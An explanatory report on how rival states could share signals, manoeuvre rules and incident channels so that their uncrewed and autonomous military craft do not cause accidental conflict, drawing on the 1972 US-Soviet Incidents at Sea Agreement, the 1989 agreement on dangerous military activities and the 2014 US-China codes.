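# Shared Technical Standards and Protocols Between Rival Autonomous Military Systems as a Way to Prevent Accidental Conflict

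## How autonomous systems could cause a conflict by accident, and what a shared standard would change

Shared technical standards between rival military systems are signals, manoeuvres and lines of communication that hostile states agree on in advance so that their forces do not mistake an accident for an attack. Navies and air forces have used such arrangements for crewed ships and aircraft for decades. The best known is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. Interest in them has revived because many of the craft that now patrol disputed seas and airspace have no crew. A captain who sees a foreign ship turn towards his own can radio it, or conclude that the other helmsman has made a mistake. An uncrewed craft responds as its makers designed it to, and the officer facing it usually has no way of knowing what they designed it to do.

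An *uncrewed system* is a vessel, aircraft or vehicle with nobody aboard. An operator steers some of these remotely, over a radio or satellite link. An *autonomous system* is an uncrewed system whose software chooses its actions for some period without a human operator. Many craft can switch between remote control and autonomy, and an observer cannot see the switch. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats remotely controlled and autonomous armed craft as practically indistinguishable, because autonomy is mostly a matter of software.

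### Autonomous weapons in use

In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. Some old devices already fit this definition, such as landmines, which explode when someone steps on them. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area until its sensors find a target, comes close enough that CNAS sees little point in distinguishing it from an autonomous weapon.

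In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker confirmed that two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), this was a one-off test, and Ukraine's rules still prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. On 6 July, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. In the wreckage of the drones that attacked the city, Ukrainian investigators found cameras, small Nvidia computers and code for recognising certain kinds of target, but no antenna through which an operator could have reached them, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of a New York Times investigation. An operator apparently sent the drone towards the station, and the software picked the final target there, perhaps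 the propane tanks. These findings come from one side of the war, though Times reporters saw the remains of two similar drones. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

Such cases are still exceptions. Both armies have used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator has already chosen. Official statements also seem to conflict. In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, yet a senior Red Cross official said in Al-Monitor's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as targeting a person. Castellanos-Jankiewicz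 (2026) wrote in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators at Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim".

A shared standard is meant for rival forces that are not fighting each other and want to keep it that way. It is not meant for a war like the one between Russia and Ukraine, in which each side wants its drones to hit the other. Encounters between rivals that are not fighting are fairly common. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) mentions escalatory incidents with drones in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

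### Four routes to an accident

Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes escalation as an increase in the scope or intensity of what states do to each other, which happens when one of them crosses a threshold. *Accidental escalation* happens when an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a collision, makes a conflict grow. *Inadvertent escalation* happens when a state acts deliberately and provokes a response it did not foresee. If a drone strays over a border because its navigation fails, any conflict that follows is accidental. If a government sends the drone over on purpose, thinking the flight harmless, and the neighbour responds with missiles, the escalation is inadvertent.

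**A malfunction or a lost link.** Machine-learning software learns from examples, and its performance can collapse without warning when conditions don't resemble them, a weakness engineers call brittleness. Armed forces want autonomy partly so that a craft can carry on when distance or jamming cuts its control link, but then nobody can call it back. The drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so they could not be recalled once launched. Suppose two governments agree on Tuesday to withdraw from a disputed strait, but a patrol craft that has been out of contact since Monday continues its mission into Wednesday. To the other side, this looks like bad faith. CNAS cites the Battle of New Orleans as a precedent with human soldiers. British and American troops fought it because news that their governments had made peace had not yet reached them.

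Software can mistake a harmless event for an attack. In a scenario from Puscas, an air-defence system guarding a base sorts its sensor data in real time and classifies an unusual glare on the horizon as a missile attack. It has eight seconds to respond, so it launches interceptors, and other states' early-warning systems then detect real missiles in the air. A similar error occurred in 1983, when the Soviet satellite system Oko mistook sunlight on clouds for the engines of ballistic missiles and reported an American nuclear attack, as Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* recounts. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, disbelieved the warning and reported a malfunction. Oko involved no machine learning, as Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. But a learning system would have its own weakness, because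 developers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks for lack of enough real ones.

Less serious encounters have the same problem. In an example from CNAS, a government tells its forces to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An officer can interpret that order during the encounter, but a programmer has to turn it into distances, speeds and bearings months before anyone knows what the encounter will look like.

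Two programs can start a conflict by accident when they react to each other. Suppose a patrol drone is programmed to move closer whenever a foreign craft does, and the foreign craft has the same instruction. Each move is a reasonable response to the last, yet the pair can go from watching to ramming before anyone at either headquarters has looked at a screen. Writers on the subject nearly always cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. By the American regulators' account, a mutual fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first absorbed the contracts and about ten minutes later began selling hard. The fund's program responded to the higher trading volume by selling faster, as The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) explains. The fast traders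 then passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which added still more volume with few real buyers behind it. The futures fell about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.44 in the afternoon, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and the worst came a minute later. On this account, all the programs worked as written.

The analogy with the flash crash has limits. Share prices rebounded shortly afterwards, whereas the loss of a ship is permanent. Euromoney's *Securities trading*, which records the rebound, also notes that some traders doubted the official explanation of the crash. Craft at sea have to cover physical distance, which slows the loop of action and reaction, so the closest military parallel is probably between missiles and air defences. Markets also have a referee. After the crash, exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five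 minutes if its price swung by 10 per cent within five minutes, a rule that CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes as a circuit breaker. Paul Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such referee. Defense One (2015) recommends keeping a human in the loop to do the same job. That helps, but a commander whose systems pause while the rival's continue may lose, and will be tempted to remove the pause, so both sides need to adopt the circuit breaker.

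**Doubt about intent.** If a drone fires on a patrol boat, the boat's government must decide whether somebody meant it to. CNAS notes that even when a system works perfectly, outsiders cannot tell whether its behaviour matched any commander's intention. The same doubt exists about human crews, who sometimes exceed their orders. Autonomy makes it worse because a true claim of malfunction sounds like an excuse, and a deliberate attacker can falsely claim one. This doubt can also turn any of the other mishaps into a conflict, because the victim retaliates based on what it believes happened.

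### What rivals could standardise

A *confidence-building measure* (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary and not legally binding, that states take to lower the risk of misreading each other. CNAS uses four categories from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting operations or readiness. The practice grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and an early example was the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. CBMs do not always prevent violence. India and China had several agreements about their disputed border, but deadly clashes still began there in 2020. CNAS suggests the agreements may have kept the death toll down, since the troops fought with fists and clubs and mostly did not use firearms.

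A standard for uncrewed craft could cover three things. One is a *status signal*, a standard message or marking that shows what a craft is or what state it is in, for example that it has lost its control link. Lights, paint, flags or a radio broadcast could carry it. However, a craft could display a false signal, and CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

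A *rule of behaviour* is an agreed manoeuvre or limit for a given encounter, for example both craft turning to starboard when they meet head-on. Compliance with such a rule is easier to verify than compliance with any agreement about software, because a foreign navy can watch what the craft does but will never get to read its code.

An *incident channel* is an agreed route for officials or officers to notify each other of an accident and ask about it. It is used only after an accident has happened, and it depends on the other side answering. CNAS judges that China's leaders seem to regard military links with the United States as a reward for less hostile behaviour. If so, they would be most likely to stop answering in the weeks when the channel is most useful.

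These measures address different dangers. A lost-link signal lets the other side recognize that a wandering craft has lost contact with its operators. A minimum distance gives programmers on both sides the same line between a harmless pass and a threatening one. An incident channel lets a government explain that an action was a fault before the other government decides how to respond, but it is too slow to stop two programs reacting to each other in a loop. Only a rule already in both programs could help there, such as a requirement to turn away and increase the distance after a set number of close approaches.

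This is much less than soldiers usually mean by interoperability. *Alliance interoperability* is deep exchange of data and control between partners' systems, usually over encrypted links. For example, one ally's drone might send video to another's headquarters or take instructions from it. *Minimal interoperability* is the few open signals and rules that rivals would need to share to avoid accidents, without sharing data or control. A rival needs to know which way a drone will turn, but not what it can see. Signals between rivals must be readable by everyone, whereas allies want links that outsiders cannot read.

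### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes between two encounters that can look identical on a radar screen. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is side A's payoff and the second is side B's. The sizes of the payoffs are illustrative.

In the first encounter two craft meet head-on in open water and neither side wants anything except to get past.

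| | B turns to starboard | B turns to port |
|---|---|---|
| **A turns to starboard** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **A turns to port** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game. A and B pass safely if both turn to their own right or both turn to their own left, and they collide if they choose differently. With no rule, random guesses produce a collision half the time and an average payoff of −4.5. But once A expects that B will more likely than not turn right, A does best by turning right too, and the same is true for B. A published rule therefore enforces itself, because breaking it hurts whoever breaks it. One state could even start by declaring a rule alone, which CNAS compares to announcing "I will drive on the right side of the road" and inviting everyone else to do the same.

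Now put the same two craft in waters that both states claim, where giving way looks like conceding the claim.

| | B gives way | B holds course |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A holds course** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is the game of chicken. A collision is still the worst result for both sides, but each side's best result is that the other yields. A rule specifying which craft must give way could settle a single encounter, since a side that expects the other to hold course does better to yield. But such a rule is hard to agree on and hard to keep. Neither state will sign a rule under which it always yields in waters it calls its own, and each can gain by convincing the other that it never yields. Rules can also break down when following them is dangerous. In the First World War, the old law on capturing merchant ships required submarines to surface, which exposed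 them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. In 2023, a Russian aircraft harassed and struck an American drone over the Black Sea even though a rule required its pilot to keep clear.

Removing the crew probably makes this second game worse. Suppose B holds course with probability *p*. A then expects −*p* from giving way and 1 − 11*p* from holding course, and the two are equal when *p* is one in ten. If both sides hold course with that probability, they collide in one meeting out of a hundred. If the loss from a collision falls from 10 to 3 because nobody is aboard, holding course is worth 1 − 4*p*, the two choices are equal when *p* is one in three, and the craft collide in one meeting out of nine. The loss from each collision is smaller, but the average loss to each side rises from 0.1 to about 0.33 per meeting. Real admirals do not randomise like this, but the direction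 of the effect is consistent with a concern in the 2021 CNAS report that leaders may accept more risk when they believe fewer lives are at stake.

In a game of chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. A military can make a similar commitment by deploying an autonomous system with no instruction for giving way. But the other side cannot see the code, so it may not believe that the system won't give way until the two collide. If both sides deploy such systems, a collision is certain.

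### The record of accidental wars

The case for shared standards assumes that accidents between armed forces can start wars, but there is little historical support for this assumption. CNAS proposes measures of this kind in its 2024 report but acknowledges that few major wars have begun with an accident or a misread encounter. Puscas agrees and adds that when tensions were very high, leaders more often than not looked for a way out.

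The second Gulf of Tonkin incident is the usual example of something close to an accidental war. On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported an attack by torpedo boats, largely because of misleading radar and sonar readings. Historians now generally accept that no attack took place. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and three days later Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia. But the United States was already deeply involved in the conflict, and a real skirmish had taken place two days earlier. The false alarm prompted a wider war that had other causes.

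Those who still worry say conditions have changed. CNAS argues that in naval missile warfare, the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win, and that a smaller fleet can become the larger one within minutes by firing a surprise salvo. Chinese doctrine stresses sudden attack, and missiles do the most damage to aircraft still on the ground and ships still in port. Each side therefore has reason to fear attacking second after an ambiguous collision. Horowitz describes the opposite condition, strategic stability, as one in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis, so war starts only if someone deliberately chooses it. Faster decisions by software, or by officers relying on it, would leave less time to find out what had happened.

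Machine speed is the stronger part of this reply because it bears on the sceptics' own evidence. Past near misses largely ended safely because people held back: Petrov doubted what his screen showed, and other officers and leaders found reasons to wait. If software makes those decisions instead, the record is a poor guide to the new risk. How often that will happen is uncertain. CNAS expected in 2021 that humans would still decide how to respond to most incidents, and losing a drone puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing sailors. Horowitz, writing mainly about nuclear forces, allows that fear of AI accidents could make leaders more cautious about where they let algorithms act, but holds that there is too little evidence yet to say which way the effect will go. Whoever is right about accidental wars, a collision that starts no war can still harden public opinion and deepen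 each side's suspicion of the other.

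## The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews often risked collisions on purpose. Soviet bombers flew low past American carriers, warships steered alongside each other until their hulls touched, and both sides made threatening runs at each other. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber that had made several close passes at the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its whole crew. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker, which had moved to stop them disrupting flight operations on the carrier USS Hornet. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) treats these episodes as the culmination of nearly a decade of dangerous encounters.

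The Soviet Union built a large ocean-going fleet after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the two navies met more often. The historian David Winkler, cited in a U.S. Naval Institute article, attributes the incidents to this build-up. Each navy wanted to collect intelligence on the other and to show that nobody could drive it off.

The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. John Warner led the American side, initially as under secretary of the Navy (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). He was secretary by the time he signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during the summit between Nixon and Brezhnev. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed for the Soviet Union. Pedrozo thinks the arrangement benefited the Soviet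 Navy by giving it a direct relationship with its American counterpart, something the Red Army did not have.

### Rules and banned acts

INCSEA requires captains to follow the existing international collision rules, which settle, for example, who gives way when two ships meet. It added little to the law on how ships avoid each other. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), the instruction that tells American crews how to apply INCSEA, identifies two gaps that the agreement fills. The collision rules do not fully allow for a ship whose job is to follow another ship, and no international rules covered a military aircraft approaching a foreign warship.

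A ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision, and must not embarrass or endanger it. Ships may not hinder the other navy's formations, or vessels that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies under way. Raynova (2016) lists the banned acts in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launch objects towards its ships, or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots may not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. A navy planning something dangerous to shipping or aircraft, such as a missile exercise, must broadcast a warning, usually three to five days ahead.

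The other side can see nearly all of these acts from its own deck. Neither navy had to disclose anything about its weapons or give up any ships, which made the agreement easier to sign.

The agreement requires ships to "remain well clear" but gives no distances in metres. It set up a committee to study whether fixed distances would work in practice. In 2008 the US Navy was still telling its aircraft only to keep "a safe distance" from Russian ships. An experienced officer knows roughly what that means in a given sea and wind, but software would need a specific distance.

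### Signals

Since 1974 the two navies have had their own small signal code, which ships send by flags, flashing light, Morse or voice. Each message begins with the group YV1 to show that the signals after it come from this code and not from the International Code of Signals, which all shipping uses.

The signal UY1 followed by 120 means "I am preparing to launch/recover aircraft on true course 120." A carrier usually has to hold a steady course into the wind while its aircraft take off and land. A ship that cuts across its bow during this time endangers both crews. After receiving the signal, the other captain knows that the carrier does not intend to turn, and he can't later claim that he wasn't warned.

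The signal UY10 means "I am testing my gun systems." A turning turret looks the same whether its crew is checking the motors or preparing to fire, so the signal gives the harmless explanation in advance. A dishonest captain could use it as cover for taking aim, but the US Navy's instruction keeps the ban on pointing weapons at the other side in force during the test.

The signal PJ3 means "Caution, I have a steering casualty", so a captain who sees a foreign destroyer veering towards him can learn that its steering has failed. Because it reports a malfunction, PJ3 is the signal in the table closest to what an uncrewed craft would need. The table has no signal for a lost control link, but adding one would take a single line.

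The receiving ship answers ZL1 if it has understood the signal and ZL3 if it has received it but not understood it. Since pilots can hardly read flags, the navies may send thirteen of the signals to aircraft by voice. In the US Navy's worked example, an American warship is about to hold a gunnery exercise to the east with a Russian aircraft nearby. The ship calls the aircraft, waits for a reply, and sends "Uniform Yankee Three tack Two", where the last figure gives the direction of the danger. The pilot replies "Zulu Lima One". Neither has to speak the other's language. Crews can also practise the signals, using ZF1 to propose a session and ZF2 to end it.

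### Complaints and the yearly review

The two navies exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. American crews must report a suspected violation promptly and send a detailed account within 15 working days. Under the US Navy's instruction, conversations with the Russian attaché "are not diplomatic protests", which go through diplomats. The navies can therefore treat a complaint as a matter of seamanship, without requiring a response from either foreign minister.

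The instruction is most detailed about evidence. It recommends video above all, with part of the reporting ship in the foreground to give a sense of distance. A ship's wake is useful because it shows how the ship has been turning. The crew needs footage or a series of photographs of a gun moving to prove that somebody aimed it. The written chronology should include which signals each side sent and whether the other acknowledged them.

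These files go to the two navies' annual meeting. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) quotes John Lehman, Reagan's secretary of the Navy, on the meeting's effect. Lehman told a 1983 news conference that when a type of Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how American fighters joined up on their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. A captain thinking of cutting across a carrier's bow has to consider that his own admirals may later see the film.

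### The 1973 protocol and the 1989 agreement

The first review, in May 1973, produced a protocol in which each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. Merchant and fishing crews gained this protection without having to learn or use the special signals. According to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, twelve NATO members eventually signed incidents-at-sea agreements with Moscow. The United States was the first, and Britain followed in 1986.

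INCSEA applies only beyond the territorial sea, the belt of coastal water that belongs to the adjacent state. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a similar forum for confrontations over land and in territorial waters. A joint working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989, using INCSEA as its model. Crowe and General Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, signed the resulting agreement in June 1989.

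The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, covers four things that armed forces might do close to each other in peacetime: entering the other side's territory by accident or in distress, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering the other side in a jointly designated "Special Caution Area", and dangerously interfering with its command and control networks. Anyone who suspects such interference may tell the other side, which must stop it quickly if it finds that its own activities are the cause.

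To make this possible, the agreement has aircraft make contact on 121.5 or 243.0 megahertz, ships on 156.8 and ground units on 44.0. Aircraft then move to a working frequency to keep the emergency channels free. Milcom Monitoring Post's *Russian-US Procedures for Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (2013), a radio hobbyist's page, also gives the call signs "Port Mast" for American ships, "Bugel" for Russian ships, "Ivory Eagle" for American aircraft and "Sedlo" for Russian aircraft. Crews without a common language use set phrases, some of which the negotiators took from the civil aviation rules for intercepted aircraft. If the radio fails, crews use visual signals.

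The most detailed procedure is for straying over a border. A crew that realises it may be entering foreign territory because of bad weather, a fault or a mistake must keep trying to make contact. The other side must give it instructions and what help it can. The crew then leaves or goes to a designated place, where its hosts must look after it, protect its equipment, help it make repairs and let it contact its own attaché or consul. These duties apply even if nobody warned the host country that the craft was coming.

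### Did the agreement work?

Pedrozo, citing the retired American rear admiral Eric McVadon, writes that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of INCSEA. The drop is large, but any such count depends on what crews think worth reporting. In March 2022 the U.S. Navy complained in its *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) that American units were under-reporting incidents with Russian forces, and noted that an encounter could be safe and professional by the Navy's ordinary standards and still meet the criteria for reporting under INCSEA. The two navies had also begun negotiating after an unusually bad period, so some of the decline might have happened without the agreement.

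The 1973 Arab–Israeli war is better evidence. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, but Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them and gives INCSEA part of the credit.

All of this happened during détente, the thaw in relations of the early 1970s, which may have both calmed the two navies and produced the agreement. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, name détente as one of three reasons for the agreement, along with fear that an incident would escalate and the growing similarity of the two navies' surveillance. If détente was the main reason the navies were calmer, INCSEA should have stopped working after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

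In April 1980 the US Navy sent USS Harlan County, a landing ship, to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. It accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations of the agreement that month, six of them within eight days. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser argued that postponement would let the Soviets claim that the United States had breached the agreement and demand a renegotiation, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The US delegation went, but declined the lavish excursions of earlier years. Its Soviet hosts were rather hurt and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

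The meetings continued every year through the worst tensions of the early 1980s, though with the reduced hospitality that Winkler calls "saltines and seltzer". Earlier Soviet delegations had toured New York and Newport, while the 1981 delegation visited the Smithsonian and a home and garden shop in Virginia. Lehman said in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well", and in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. His own department ran the agreement, but as a leading advocate of Reagan's naval build-up he had little reason to flatter the Soviets.

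Détente therefore explains the signing of INCSEA better than it explains the later record. The growing similarity of the two fleets is harder to rule out as an explanation. By the 1970s the Soviet Navy was shadowing Americans all over the world and had valuable ships of its own to lose, which gave both sides a reason for restraint regardless of what politicians were saying. A review of Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* similarly concludes from it that navies coordinate partly because of political tension, not only in spite of it. There was no other pair of rival navies without an agreement to compare them with, so nobody can say how much INCSEA added to this shared interest. But it clearly gave both sides a way to act on that interest, by listing what each would stop doing and setting a date each year for complaints.

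The agreement did not prevent the best-known collision of the 1980s. On 12 February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron in the Black Sea off Crimea. The American ships were inside the twelve-mile belt that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. The United States held that warships could sail through these waters as long as they did not threaten the coastal state, a right known as innocent passage, and it sent the ships to assert that right. The Soviet Union did not accept that the right applied there, and its ships warned the Americans by radio before striking them.

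Better signals could not have helped, because both captains fully understood the situation. Each side was risking a collision to make the other yield over a legal claim, in waters that the Soviet side placed outside INCSEA. The 1989 agreement would not have settled the matter either, since its procedures for entering territory cover accidents and emergencies, and the Yorktown was there on purpose. A separate joint statement on innocent passage, in September 1989, dealt with the underlying dispute.

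Since the Cold War, Russian pilots have sometimes ignored the rules. In 2016 a Russian fighter barrel-rolled around an American reconnaissance aircraft, shortly after other Russian aircraft had buzzed a destroyer. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, described these incidents as rare hiccups in 44 years. The US Navy's complaint about under-reporting is also a sign of the agreement's durability. The Navy sent it on 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with the stated purpose of preparing for the annual consultations with the Russians.

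### What depended on a crew

JIIA, the Japan Institute of International Affairs, observes that INCSEA relied on the self-control of ship commanders. Much of its wording makes sense only on that assumption. Pilots must use "the greatest caution and prudence", and surveillance ships must not "embarrass" the ships they are watching. Some of the bans lose part of their point when nobody is aboard. Shining a searchlight at a ship's bridge, for example, is dangerous mainly because it blinds the people steering.

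The signals would be easier to transfer. UY1-120 has one meaning and one number, so software could send or interpret it more reliably than it could follow a radio conversation. But an uncrewed craft would need a receiver for the agreed channels and an instruction for each signal. If it ignored UY1 because nobody had programmed a response, its behavior would look the same to the carrier's captain as hostility.

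The review meeting depends on someone who can answer for what happened. A Soviet admiral could ask his captain why he had turned, and could punish him. With an autonomous craft, he would have to ask whoever wrote or approved its instructions. The craft's recordings may be better evidence than a sailor's film, but a navy will hesitate to hand them over because they also reveal what its sensors can detect. Software would make the review more effective in one respect, because agreed changes could take effect faster. The Americans had to retrain pilots when they agreed to change how they approached Soviet bombers, whereas an update could change the behaviour of every craft of a given type within days.

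On paper, the 1989 agreement fits remotely controlled craft surprisingly well. It defines aircraft and ships without mentioning a crew. Its "personnel" are any people who serve in or work for the armed forces, and its "commander" is whoever has authority to command the craft, which could include a remote operator. Its ban on interfering with the systems that control "personnel and equipment" could plausibly cover jamming a drone's control link. But the procedure for straying over a border requires the intruder's personnel to know what is happening and to call ahead, and an operator who has lost the link may not know where the drone is. The operator could still telephone a warning if an incident channel were open at the time.

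INCSEA itself is narrower. Its first article defines a warship by the formula then usual in the law of the sea, as a ship under a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew who are under regular naval discipline" (wording from another treaty, printed in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). It defines aircraft as manned military aircraft. An uncrewed vessel might still qualify as a naval auxiliary, or its owner might argue that operators ashore are its crew. *From technology to law*, a study of sea drones, notes that lawyers dispute what "manned" means. The definition of aircraft leaves less room for argument, and the Russian pilot who struck the American drone in 2023 could argue that the agreement did not protect it.

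## The 2014 codes for encounters between Chinese and US forces

American and Chinese officers have had most of the tools of INCSEA for more than a decade. Their safety talks began in 1998. In April 2014 Pacific navies adopted a common code for chance meetings at sea, and that November the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on safe encounters. Some of the wording closely follows the US–Soviet agreement, but the results have been poorer. The texts also only partly cover uncrewed craft.

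### The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea

The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a meeting of the region's naval leaders held every two years, considered a multilateral version of INCSEA in 1994. Delegates saw too many drawbacks but liked the ship-to-ship signals. In 2000 a working group introduced a Code for Unalerted Encounters at Sea, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. In April 2014 the Chinese navy hosted the symposium in Qingdao, where 21 navies backed the present version, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which is mostly about ships with crews.

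CUES is voluntary and, by its own terms, is not an international agreement or treaty. A Japanese blog reproduces the text in two languages as *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019). Navies outside the symposium may also adopt the code. The symposium will not arbitrate disputes over incidents, and the code provides no annual review at which navies could show each other film of them.

The language is also softer than INCSEA's. It describes acts that the US–Soviet agreement bans as ones "the prudent commander might generally avoid". The list of acts is close to INCSEA's and includes aiming fire-control radars as well as guns. A fire-control radar guides a weapon to its target, so a crew that detects one pointing at its ship may have seconds to decide whether a missile will follow.

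Radio is the preferred way to communicate. Ships and aircraft use the same channels as in the 1989 US–Soviet agreement and speak English unless both sides prefer another language. A captain who does not know the other ship's name calls "unknown station" and adds that ship's position, course or speed so that the right ship answers. Where possible, crews use phrases from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "Alpha" means that divers are in the water nearby, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Asia-Pacific navies sign agreement to improve communication*.

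Manoeuvring signals can be sent in two stages. A ship sends "Execute to follow, turn port 270" and repeats it, but nobody turns until a separate order comes, which gives the listener time to decode the message. T2030 means that something starts at 20.30, and 2130T means that it ends at 21.30. All of this would be easy to program, but the code lets captains choose whether to tell each other their positions and intentions.

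The rule on distance is looser. Captains should keep a "safe distance", which the code measures in nautical miles without setting a number. They have to weigh visibility, traffic, how well both ships handle, wind and sea, engine reliability, crew training, and how well they understand the other ship's intentions. Two destroyers approaching head-on at 20 knots each close a nautical mile in 90 seconds. One captain may think a mile is ample on a clear day while the other thinks it reckless, and both can claim to have followed the code.

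CUES is more exact about breakdowns. A ship that loses its steering or its main engines should give at least six short blasts on its whistle. By day it hoists two black balls, and by night it shows two red lights, one above the other. Other ships then keep clear.

### The memorandum and the consultation talks

The talks take their name from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of January 1998. American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it sounded like the Cold War. The MMCA included a yearly confidential meeting modeled on INCSEA's, which the two countries take turns hosting, but not INCSEA's signals. VOV World reported that Colonel Ian Francis, who led the American delegation in 2024, called the MMCA his command's "primary means to directly discuss" air and sea safety with the Chinese military.

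Two encounters in the air contributed to the memorandum. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter dangerously intercepted an American P-8 patrol aircraft. Nobody was hurt, but The National Interest's *MOUs* says this second encounter made Washington want results before a summit that November. The defense ministers, Chuck Hagel and Chang Wanquan, signed the memorandum, and Presidents Obama and Xi announced it on 12 November. The two ministries also signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities.

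The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) opens by listing what the two sides already accept, including the collision regulations for ships, the MMCA and CUES. One annex defines terms. Another sets rules for encounters between ships and has a section called "Rules for Establishing Mutual Trust at Sea", which includes language from INCSEA on simulated attacks. In September 2015 the two ministries added an annex on encounters between aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015) allows them to change or add annexes whenever both agree, so an annex on uncrewed craft would not require a new memorandum.

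Observers doubted from the start how much the memorandum would achieve. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) called it a step forward but predicted further incidents because it did not address the two countries' basic disagreement. A year later, Marine Link described their protocols as mostly non-binding and open to interpretation.

### Where uncrewed craft fit

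CUES counts flying drones as naval aircraft. The guidelines on air encounters that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in 2018 also cover drones, because a footnote defines military aircraft as "manned and unmanned" (Centre for International Law, *2018 Guidelines for Air Military Encounters*, 2018). The United States and China backed these guidelines in principle that October (AFP, *US, China back military air rules to avoid mishaps*, 2018).

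It is less clear whether CUES covers uncrewed vessels. Its definition of a "naval ship" includes warships, naval auxiliaries and submarines, but does not mention uncrewed ones. CUES takes its terms from international law, under which a warship normally has a crew. But its own definition of an auxiliary requires only that the armed forces own or exclusively control the vessel and use it for non-commercial government service. A navy could argue that an uncrewed patrol boat meets that test, and a rival could reply that the drafters had supply ships in mind. CNAS concludes that uncrewed surface ships need new or amended agreements, and that even the provisions on aerial drones probably need updating before those drones become fully autonomous.

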